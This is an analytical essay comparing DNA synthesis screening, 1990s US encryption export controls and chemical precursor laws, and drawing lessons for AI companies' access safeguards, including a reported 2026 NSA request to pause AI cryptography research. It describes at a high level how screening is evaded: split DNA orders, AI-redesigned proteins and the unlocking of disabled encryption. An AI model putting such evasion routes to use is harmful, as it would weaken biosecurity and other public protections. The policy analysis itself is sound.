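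A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four of the updated tools would still detect the redesigned genes if someone ordered them in fragments. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Although several of the researchers work for companies that develop or use screening software, they call the search for other methods urgent.

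The danger of the missed designs is less certain. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that researchers have confirmed in the laboratory that only some of these redesigned proteins work. An attacker would have to find out which ones do, which takes skill and time.

An alternative is to predict what a sequence does rather than check what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for this and suggests starting with toxins, which are easier to model than a virus's ability to spread. *Know Your Scientist* is pessimistic about such predictions for new proteins. A DNA company also often has less information than the developer of a design tool, because it may see only a fragment of the sequence.

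A company could also refuse every sequence it doesn't recognise, which would amount to withholding all new DNA. Baum and colleagues reject this because biologists routinely order new sequences, including random ones, so the rule would ban much legitimate research. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, tried by Google DeepMind, of adding a hidden watermark to proteins designed with AI. A DNA company could use the watermark to tell where a design came from, but not whether it was dangerous. An attacker could avoid the watermark by using a design tool that doesn't add one.

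### Companies that don't screen

IGSC members handle an estimated 80 percent of global DNA synthesis. But their voluntary screening probably stops far fewer than 80 percent of determined attackers, because someone a member turns away can try a company outside the group.

Companies outside the group have understandable reasons not to screen. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, they have to hire specialists in several fields or pay for commercial software, which becomes harder to afford as the price of DNA falls. Many also promise customers never to show their sequences to anyone else, since a sequence can be a valuable trade secret. The new US policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. An AI developer that verifies its users similarly risks losing them to a less careful rival.

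Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that an attacker should not be able to work out easily which companies might let an order through. The new US policy is in tension with this goal because the government will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists need the list to follow the rules, but it also narrows an attacker's search to the companies that aren't on it.

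### Split orders

Even careful companies can miss a dangerous order when a customer splits it among several of them. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and no company could tell that others were supplying the rest.

Screening shorter pieces makes this harder, which is one reason the US threshold has come down. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, told *Science* that even under the new 50-letter limit, someone could still buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers. Joshua and colleagues agree that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because methods for assembling DNA from short pieces have improved.

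A short piece of DNA carries little information, so screening each one separately would produce many false alarms. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*, therefore recommend judging pieces together. In this form of conduct screening, the software would check how much of a dangerous gene the pieces cover and whether someone could join them up.

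Detecting an order split across companies requires shared records, which conflict with customers' privacy. SecureDNA scrambles each short stretch of DNA in an order with a secret key divided among several servers, so that no single server holds the whole key. A central database can then record which parts of a controlled virus customers have ordered, and from which supplier, without access to the rest of the order or the customer's identity. If the parts together begin to cover the whole virus, the system can alert suppliers or the police. It can detect this only if most suppliers join.

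AI companies have less information to screen with than DNA synthesis companies do. OpenAI can look for a plan spread over several of its own accounts, but it can't see what the same person asks Claude or a model running on their own computer. Text is also harder to compare than DNA, because fragments of a virus have fixed places in a known genome, while a set of innocent-sounding questions could belong to many different projects.

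### Machines, volume and speed

Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site, so they don't need a supplier. Most of these machines don't screen anything. Under the new US policy, any synthesiser that a federally funded laboratory buys must refuse jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back older machines but doesn't require it.

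An older DNA synthesizer resembles an open-weight model because its owner can use it without anyone's permission. But manufacturers can build locks into the hardware of future synthesizers, whereas an open-weight model's safeguards are only software.

DNA companies also have far fewer transactions to judge than AI companies. Baum and colleagues expect about four wrongful denials a day worldwide, which at a rate of one in 5,000 implies around 20,000 sequences a day. They also expect about 50 legitimate requests a day for controlled sequences. If each of these requests took a person 15.6 minutes to review, the average in the study by Acelas and colleagues, reviewing them all would take about 13 hours of work a day. If an AI service received 100 million requests a day and flagged a similar share, 0.27 percent, reviewing them at the same speed would take 70,000 hours a day, or nearly 9,000 full-time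 reviewers. This is why AI companies approve a user once and then rely mostly on automated monitoring, whereas a DNA company has time to ask about a particular order.

The DNA company also has more time than an AI company, because it needs days to make and ship an order and can stop partway through if something looks wrong. The parcel goes to a physical address, and the recipient still needs a laboratory and considerable skill to turn its contents into a virus. An AI model answers in seconds, and a criminal who receives a working exploit can run it immediately.

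In biology, someone who gets dangerous advice from a model may still have to buy DNA, which gives the supplier a chance to stop them. FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it in June 2026, along with leaders of American DNA companies. If every supplier screened reliably, a model that answered a dangerous question by mistake would do less expected harm, and AI developers could justify answering more of the biology questions they now block.

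## Cryptography export controls: weakening a product for most of the world

DNA companies sell most customers everything except a few sequences, whereas US encryption policy for much of the 1990s limited most foreign customers to a weakened product. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but abroad only banks and a few other favoured buyers could get it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects both shoppers' card numbers and foreign armies' orders, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep reading those orders.

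### Forty bits

US law treated encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a two-year study for Congress, reports that a company needed a State Department licence to export it, that the department could take as long as it liked to decide, and that no court could review the decision. Officials even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if they had an interface that let customers add it.

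In 1992 the government agreed to a faster export route for mass-market software whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a one or a zero, so a 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possible strings. An attacker with no better method has to try them in turn, and each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit message in eight days on a single $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second.

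| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all on the student's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of breaking it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A student could then no longer break it, but a government could, since a thousand such computers, costing $83 million, would finish in under three years. Lengthening the key from 40 to 128 bits multiplies the work by 2⁸⁸, which is too much for any budget. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and supposed that it was a political compromise.

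The same rules set a 512-bit limit on a different kind of key, which a browser and a website use to agree on a secret. An attacker can break this kind by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key, so a 512-bit key was weaker than its length suggests.

The law didn't limit encryption inside the United States, but many Americans still got weak encryption. Software companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions cost far more than writing them. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in shops but offered a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too, and most Americans took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected that many wouldn't.

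### Looser rules, 1996 to 2000

The *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It proposed letting companies export 56-bit encryption easily. Stronger products could be exported quickly to a list of approved companies, provided that the user would hand over decrypted information when the law required it. This second proposal resembles the AI programmes that give verified users more access in return for monitoring.

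The Clinton administration wanted a different condition for loosening export controls. American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported that Vice President Al Gore tied looser controls to industry's acceptance of key escrow, under which users leave a copy of their keys with a trusted third party. Investigators could get the key from that party without breaking the encryption. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

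Few customers wanted such a system, and computers were getting faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days, using a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that year. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a one-time technical review. Some restrictions on exports to foreign governments and embargoed countries remained.

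### A gate for banks

Banks had persuaded the government early on that they needed better protection, and products made only for banking could use keys of any length. But customers increasingly reached their bank through an ordinary browser, and the browser's export version had weak encryption. From 1997, companies could get around this with server-gated cryptography.

The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* describes how export browsers could use strong encryption with approved sites. Netscape and Microsoft included the strong encryption code in these browsers but switched it off. Every secure website already had a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. A few authorities got permission to issue a special certificate to approved organisations. A browser in Paris would switch to 128-bit encryption when it detected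 a French bank's special certificate, then return to 40-bit encryption when it connected to an ordinary shop.

The check applied to the website, so the government didn't have to vet millions of browser users. *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* reports that certificate authorities signed contracts promising to serve only authorised organisations, such as financial institutions. One certificate authority, VeriSign, later received permission to serve several broad categories of customer in 44 countries.

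This design suited the NSA's purposes well. A foreign official under surveillance could use strong encryption to check a bank balance but not to write to a colleague. The design was much less useful to a foreign clinic, which had as good a reason as a bank to protect its records but might not fall into an approved category. The government published no count of such organisations, so nobody can calculate how often the rules denied strong encryption to an honest one.

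It also had a technical weakness, which it shares with AI classifiers that sit in front of an unchanged model. The full capability was on every user's computer, but disabled. An Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, gave away a program called Fortify that turned on strong encryption in export copies of Netscape's browser without a special certificate. Anyone with something to hide could install it, but most people never heard of it and kept using 40-bit encryption.

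Screening lost its purpose when the export rules changed, which Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography* dates to January 14, 2000. New browsers came with strong encryption switched on, but certificate authorities kept selling the special certificates. According to the University of Cambridge page, these typically cost much more than ordinary ones "despite differing only by a few bits". They helped only people with old browsers, who would have been safer with a free upgrade.

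### Did the controls work?

The government hoped to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they couldn't stop it. Licensing also gave them a detailed look at each new product. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic agencies intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted.

The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. But few Americans encrypted their messages either, even though it was legal, so the council thought indifference probably explained part of the low use abroad.

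Critics said foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. The committee looked at the brochures and manuals of some of the foreign products and found poor work. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and the manual for another product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". American products weren't necessarily better. Still, not every product is a good substitute, so a long list of suppliers overstates how easily a buyer could replace what the controls withheld.

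Foreign products improved with time. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found 805 of them from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some American companies also moved development abroad. C2Net, based in California, had its Stronghold web server written outside the country so it could sell the full-strength version anywhere. Tech Monitor reported the committee's warning that overly strict controls would lead foreign competitors to supply what American companies could not.

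The controls had the least effect on the most important targets. Major powers wrote their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and the committee noted that hostile states were the least likely to have scruples about pirating American software. The 40-bit limit therefore mainly exposed ordinary users and smaller organisations. A trusted-access programme that stops amateurs but admits state-backed hackers has the same problem, but the export controls also weakened the protection of everyone they excluded. The committee heard of one case in which intruders copied files from a multinational's support office in China. File encryption would have limited the damage, but strong American products were hard to get because a Chinese company owned the office.

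The amount of intelligence that the export limits produced remains largely secret. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members received classified briefings, and the committee concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without them. The best public evidence that weak foreign encryption was valuable comes from a separate operation. In 2020 The Washington Post described an internal CIA history of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned. The company sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments, and the history called the operation the intelligence coup of the century. The case shows how valuable intercepted messages can be, but it doesn't show how many the export limits supplied, because Crypto AG's buyers believed that their machines were secure, whereas anyone could read in the newspaper that 40-bit encryption was weak.

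### FREAK and Logjam

The clearest harm came 15 years after the government lifted most of the controls. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, programmers added export-grade methods to the options so that American servers could connect securely with foreign browsers. Nobody needed these methods after 2000, but many servers still accepted them.

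In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA and at Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. It works when an attacker controls part of the connection, such as the wireless network in a café. The browser requests strong encryption, but the attacker changes the request to one for the export version, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. A correctly written browser would reject a key it hadn't requested, but Apple's Safari, Android's built-in browser and Internet Explorer all had bugs that made them accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which at the time took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing. Because many servers used the same export key until someone restarted them, factoring one key could expose many visitors.

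A University of Michigan team scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export keys of this kind. When the attack was disclosed, 36.7 percent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted them, as did 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains. The NSA's website was among the vulnerable sites. The share of trusted servers that accepted the keys fell to 6.5 percent as administrators switched the old methods off. These figures overstate how many connections an attacker could have read, because the visitor's browser also had to have the bug.

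Logjam followed in May. It targeted Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret, and exploited a flaw in the negotiation itself, so even browsers without bugs were at risk. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites accepted the export version, and 82 percent of those relied on the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

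Researchers found both flaws before anyone had publicly documented a criminal using them, so the harm may have been mostly the cost of repairs. But the flaws also endangered Americans, whom the controls were never meant to affect, through software written long after the policy ended. A developer that only withholds an AI capability doesn't leave a weak mode like this in other people's systems. Making a model worse at a security task while still letting it write software is more dangerous, because flaws the model misses could stay in those programs for years.

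### Code as speech

The controls also led to two court cases about whether the government can require a licence to publish a computer program. In 1994, officials let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook with complete programs printed in it, but said he needed a licence to export the same programs on a diskette.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, two of three judges on a federal appeals panel sided with him in May 1999. The panel considered source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Requiring permission to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.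 The judges objected in particular that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants couldn't get a prompt court review. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's decision, so the decision isn't binding precedent. The new export rules arrived before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code. But it said that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate those functions. Such a regulation has to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it can't restrict much more speech than necessary.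 The court struck nothing down and sent the case back for a decision under the new export rules.

Neither case limits what Anthropic or OpenAI may refuse to answer, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. They matter when the government orders the restriction. A law that required a licence to publish a paper on training methods, or the source code for them, would face a First Amendment challenge based on *Junger*.

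A model's weights are harder to fit into this reasoning. People don't write them line by line and can't read billions of numbers as an explanation. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open the status of object code, the form of a program meant for machines. A researcher could answer that scientists publish weights so that others can study them, which is close to the exchange of ideas that *Junger* protects.

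A model's answers look more like ordinary speech, and users have an interest in receiving information even if the model has no rights of its own. Courts haven't settled whether those answers are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if other courts disagree, under *Junger* the government could probably restrict a working exploit more easily than an essay about the same flaw, because the exploit does something as soon as someone runs it. The *Bernstein* panel's concern about unchecked discretion seems more useful to a company challenging an order like the one of June 2026, because it is about how officials decide, whatever they are licensing.

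### The dispute of December 2026

In late 2026 the NSA reportedly wanted to restrict the use of AI to break encryption. AI companies had been testing how well their models could do this. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newly designed method for signing digital documents, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

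On December 2 the NSA and two other government bodies announced that American companies had disclosed findings that affected the security of some current encryption but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't say which encryption was affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that followed, including one source's report that P-256, a widely used method, was broken in the technical sense that cryptographers give the word. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects many websites and online banks.

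The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had stopped too and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that every company had complied. The agency disputed the reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

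In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses but didn't mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their models, both those they sell and those they keep in-house, to prevent them from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption. This withholds the capability from customers and will affect honest cryptographers as well as criminals. Cryptographers find out whether a cipher is safe by attacking it, and the ciphers that most need testing are the ones in wide use.

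The NSA's reported proposals would restrict access to the research itself. According to Geo News, people in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work, and the agency would get a first look at significant findings. It isn't clear whether the government intends these to be binding rules. A clearance requires a far more thorough check than any AI company makes, but the government normally grants one only to citizens, so companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep them off the work. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

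Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objects to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that people who find a serious weakness should disclose it carefully, so others have time to fix it. But she argues that encryption has earned its reputation by surviving open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Soghoian, a security researcher, made a similar point to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, sided with the government and said it should decide who sees such work.

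The risk of theft is a better argument for a pause than the hope of a lasting monopoly. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and China can't steal a method that nobody has developed yet. A pause could also give organisations time to replace vulnerable encryption with newer standards, which use different mathematics and which the companies say the findings don't affect.

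Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer. Yet one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If those estimates hold for code-breaking, which is far from certain, a foreign laboratory could find the same weaknesses well before most of the internet has changed its encryption. American researchers who had stopped looking would then be less able to warn people which systems to replace first.

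## Chemical precursors: limits, buyer records and prescriptions

A precursor is a chemical that people can turn into something more dangerous, such as an explosive or an illegal drug. Many precursors are also ordinary household products, so governments rarely ban them outright. Often they let everyone buy a weak version or a small amount, and check only the people who want more. Diluted hydrogen peroxide, for example, is still strong enough to bleach hair. The American encryption rules also gave most foreigners a weaker product, but its 40-bit key was too weak for honest users.

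### Concentration limits on explosives precursors

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sets the limits for the EU. A member of the public can buy hydrogen peroxide of up to 12 percent strength without showing identification. Above that, each country decides whether to withhold it from the public or to license individual buyers for strengths of up to 35 percent. The Regulation permits no licences for several other substances. It also lists chemicals that shops may sell at any strength, provided they report suspicious purchases.

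Before issuing a licence, officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record. The licence lasts three years at most. Anthropic similarly asks applicants for its top cybersecurity tier whether the tier below would do.

Businesses and farmers don't need a licence. Instead, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade, company details and tax number, and the intended use of the chemical. The seller can rely on those answers for a year unless the buyer's orders change significantly, and must keep them for 18 months. This is a light form of know-your-customer check, and the seller loses a sale whenever it turns someone away.

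Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for or who refuses to show identification. A shop assistant may notice things that no classifier could, but will also report some innocent customers who are just awkward.

It is hard to tell how well this works. The Regulation's preamble says that earlier rules, from 2013, reduced the threat but that the controls needed strengthening. The European Commission names five terrorist attacks between 2015 and 2019 that used home-made explosives, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five happened after the earlier rules took effect in 2014, so those rules clearly failed to stop some attackers. But nobody can count the people who gave up because they couldn't get the chemicals.

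EU countries now have to report each year how many suspicious transactions they were told about, how many people applied for licences and how many got one, and the usual reasons for refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI publish no such figures for their access programmes, although counts like these wouldn't reveal error rates by themselves.

Great Britain kept a licensing system after leaving the EU. Members of the public who want a restricted chemical above the limit must apply for a licence from the Home Office, which asks about their purpose, storage, health and criminal record. This mainly affects hobbyists, such as people who fly model aircraft on fuel containing nitromethane. A business that uses the same chemical doesn't need a licence and only has to satisfy its supplier.

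The United States has no comparable federal licence for the public. Its main programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered about 3,200 sites that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Sites had to meet security standards and submit the names of people with access so officials could check them against a terrorist watchlist. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023, after one senator blocked an extension that the House had passed by 409 votes to 1.

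The agency that ran the programme said that sites had been submitting about 300 names a day, and over the years the checks had found more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. Almost everyone checked was therefore innocent, but this matters less for site employees than for shop customers, because employees who pass barely notice the check and an insider could steal far more than a customer could buy.

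In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study of how the US could restrict access to explosives precursors. It found that the biggest gaps were in retail sales, especially online, and urged the government to concentrate on them. The committee compared bans, licences and registers of buyers, but didn't recommend one over the others, and asked the Department of Homeland Security to first analyse specific proposals more rigorously.

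### An identity check for cold medicine

The evidence is much better for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also an ingredient of methamphetamine. US police recorded more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, including finds of abandoned equipment and waste. Most American laboratories were tiny, and their owners often made the drug for their own use. The fumes and fires injured neighbours and children as well as the people making it.

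States began restricting sales that year, and Congress followed with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005. Shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter, check each buyer's photo ID and record the sale. A customer could buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. At the full adult dose of 240 milligrams a day, 9 grams lasts more than five weeks, so someone with a cold would rarely reach the limit.

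Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, measured the effects of the early rules. Thirty-five states had passed their own laws at different times between 2004 and 2006, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just acted with changes over the same months in states that hadn't. They estimated that the rules cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent. The effect was weakest for the largest laboratories, so production capacity within a state fell by only about a quarter.

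Meth lab incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007 but were back above 15,000 by 2010, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. GAO attributes the increase to a simpler small-scale production method and to "smurfing", in which a drug maker recruits many people who each buy the legal amount.

Many states connected their pharmacies to a shared electronic log that blocks a sale when the customer has reached the limit. In 2011 the system recorded 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000 attempts, or one for every 36 purchases. The figures don't show how many of the blocked customers were parents buying for a sick family. The system didn't block smurfs who stayed within the limit. In Tennessee, police found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system had blocked just one of their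 purchases.

Laboratory incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest. Police in Indiana and Tennessee found some investigations harder than before. Their older systems had let people exceed the limit and recorded it, which gave officers a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. An AI company must similarly choose whether to block a suspicious user at once or watch for longer, and watching makes sense only if the next request can't do much damage.

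### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon made pseudoephedrine a prescription medicine in July 2006, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. This was close to a ban for anyone who did not see a doctor, but doctors could still prescribe the drug. GAO tracked laboratory incidents in both states and in some neighbouring states.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
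| Oregon | 632 | 232 | 43 | 17 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | 962 | 547 | 240 | 70 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi | 561 | 359 | 182 | 960 | 937 | 321 |
| Louisiana | 178 | 144 | 54 | 163 | 218 | 70 |
| Tennessee | 2,369 | 1,751 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| United States | 24,155 | 17,866 | 6,951 | 12,971 | 15,314 | 13,530 |

GAO compared Oregon with other states, adjusting for differences such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. It estimated that the prescription law had cut the rate of laboratory incidents by more than 90 percent. But incidents in Oregon had already fallen by 63 percent in the year before the law. GAO's model compares averages for the years before and after the law, so its estimate may include part of that earlier fall. A second method also suggested that the law reduced incidents, but it matched Oregon's history too poorly for GAO to estimate the size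 of the effect.

A comparison with Washington, which required no prescription, casts doubt on the result. Between 2005 and 2011 incidents fell by 94 percent there and by 95 percent in Oregon. Oregon's rule also took effect within months of the federal one, so the effects of the two rules are hard to separate.

Two 2012 studies found that Oregon's prescription law had no significant effect. James Cunningham and colleagues found that monthly seizures had fallen close to their lowest level before the law began. Chris Stomberg and Arun Sharma, of the consulting firm Bates White, compared Oregon with other states but controlled only for regional and time trends. The Cascade Policy Institute's *Requiring a Prescription for Cold Medicine Has Not Reduced Meth Use* presents their work and calls the law a considerable burden on legitimate users. GAO attributes the disagreement to different models and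 to newer data, since the government had added many missing incidents to its database.

The evidence from Mississippi is stronger because its law came four years after the federal rules, when the state had many laboratories. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, a separate team, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), built a "synthetic" Mississippi. This is a weighted average of other places, chosen so that its laboratory seizures and other features matched the real state's before the law. Over the next two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic version. The researchers ran the same test on Washington, D.C., and every other state except Oregon, and found no effect as large.

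The exact figure depends on which states Mississippi is compared with. The synthetic state drew mainly on Tennessee, Missouri, Kentucky and Washington, D.C., and incidents were still rising in the first three. In Mississippi's other neighbours, Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, incidents fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011. Some of that fall may reflect less reporting, because federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011 and police had less reason to report them. Mississippi's decline started in 2010, before the money ran out, which suggests that the law had a real effect.

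Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015) goes further than the other critics and calls the link between the laws and the decline spurious in both states. It relies on trends in the two states and their neighbours, without statistical tests. The argument is reasonable for Oregon but doesn't explain the timing in Mississippi.

### Fewer laboratories, as much methamphetamine

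Methamphetamine remained easy to get. After states restricted precursor sales, Dobkin and colleagues found no fall in positive drug tests at workplaces or hospitals and no rise in price. The workplace estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10 percent, although those data stop in April 2006. Cunningham and colleagues also found no price change in Mississippi. A serious shortage should have raised the price, because demand for the drug hardly falls when it gets more expensive.

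By contrast, an Oregon hospital study linked the prescription law to less methamphetamine use and fewer related medical problems, as Medical Xpress (2010) reported. But Dobkin and colleagues show that positive hospital tests were falling across the country in 2006 and 2007, so in a study of one state, the national trend could easily look like an effect of that state's law.

The most likely explanation is that large producers, mostly in Mexico, replaced what small American laboratories no longer made. They already supplied most of the American market. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, some production moved back to small American laboratories, while the large producers switched to methods that don't need pseudoephedrine. Today nearly all the methamphetamine that US authorities seize and analyse is made with those methods. Regulators are still restricting more chemicals,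 and the EU's drugs agency announced controls on nine more drug precursors from September 18 (EUDA, 2026).

Displacement also occurred over shorter distances. Between October 2011 and August 2012, people with Oregon identification bought pseudoephedrine more than 30,000 times in neighbouring states. Some of them surely wanted it only for colds, but whenever Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine behind a laboratory incident, it had come from a neighbouring state. Arkansas and Alabama later required Mississippi residents, who already needed a prescription at home, to show one there too.

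Controls on precursors can reduce drug use when they hit the main suppliers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 federal action against precursor suppliers. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. But the price recovered within four months, and most of the other effects faded within 18 months. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude from the wider research that such controls were probably cost-effective at first but became less effective as producers adjusted.

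Whether the pseudoephedrine rules succeeded therefore depends on which harm one counts. When Mississippi dropped its prescription rule, a local sheriff named Hawkins said in The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022) that the rule was meant to solve "the meth lab problem", not the meth problem, and had done so. His claim has some support, since the number of children Mississippi officials found to be endangered by drugs fell by 81 percent in the rule's first year.

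The gain was small compared with all the harm that methamphetamine does. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleaning up laboratories nationwide and $32 million for injuries and deaths in them, out of a total cost of about $23 billion. Together, the two laboratory costs were about a quarter of 1 percent of the total, though they leave out police time and the care of children.

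AI companies can make the same mistake when they judge a safeguard by what happens on their own service. Anthropic will record a blocked request for an exploit as a success even if the sender then gets the exploit from another model. The company may also have lost its chance to watch the attacker. Unlike the seized laboratories, which were harmful in themselves, a request for an exploit hurts nobody until someone uses the answer.

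### What it cost people with colds

Mississippi pharmacies sold or dispensed about 749,000 packages containing pseudoephedrine in 2009 and about 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 75 percent. These figures exclude Walmart's over-the-counter sales. Some of the lost sales would have been to people making methamphetamine, but GAO couldn't tell how many. Most of the rest would have been to people who instead went without, bought something else or drove to another state. Officials in both states heard few complaints, but people who had trouble getting the medicine may not have complained.

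Nobody has measured the full cost of the extra doctors' visits. The Tan Sheet's *Research Refutes Rx-Only Pseudoephedrine Requirements* reports an estimate, promoted by the medicine industry's trade association, of $59 million a year for Oklahoma. Oklahoma had about 1,000 laboratory incidents in 2011. If a prescription law had cut them by 77 percent, as in Mississippi, each prevented incident would have cost about $76,000. GAO cites costs of around $50,000 to decontaminate an average site and over $2,000 for the police response. Even on the industry's estimate, if injuries are also counted, a prescription rule might come close to paying for itself where laboratories are common. It would be very hard to justify in a state with 11 incidents a year, like Oregon in 2011.

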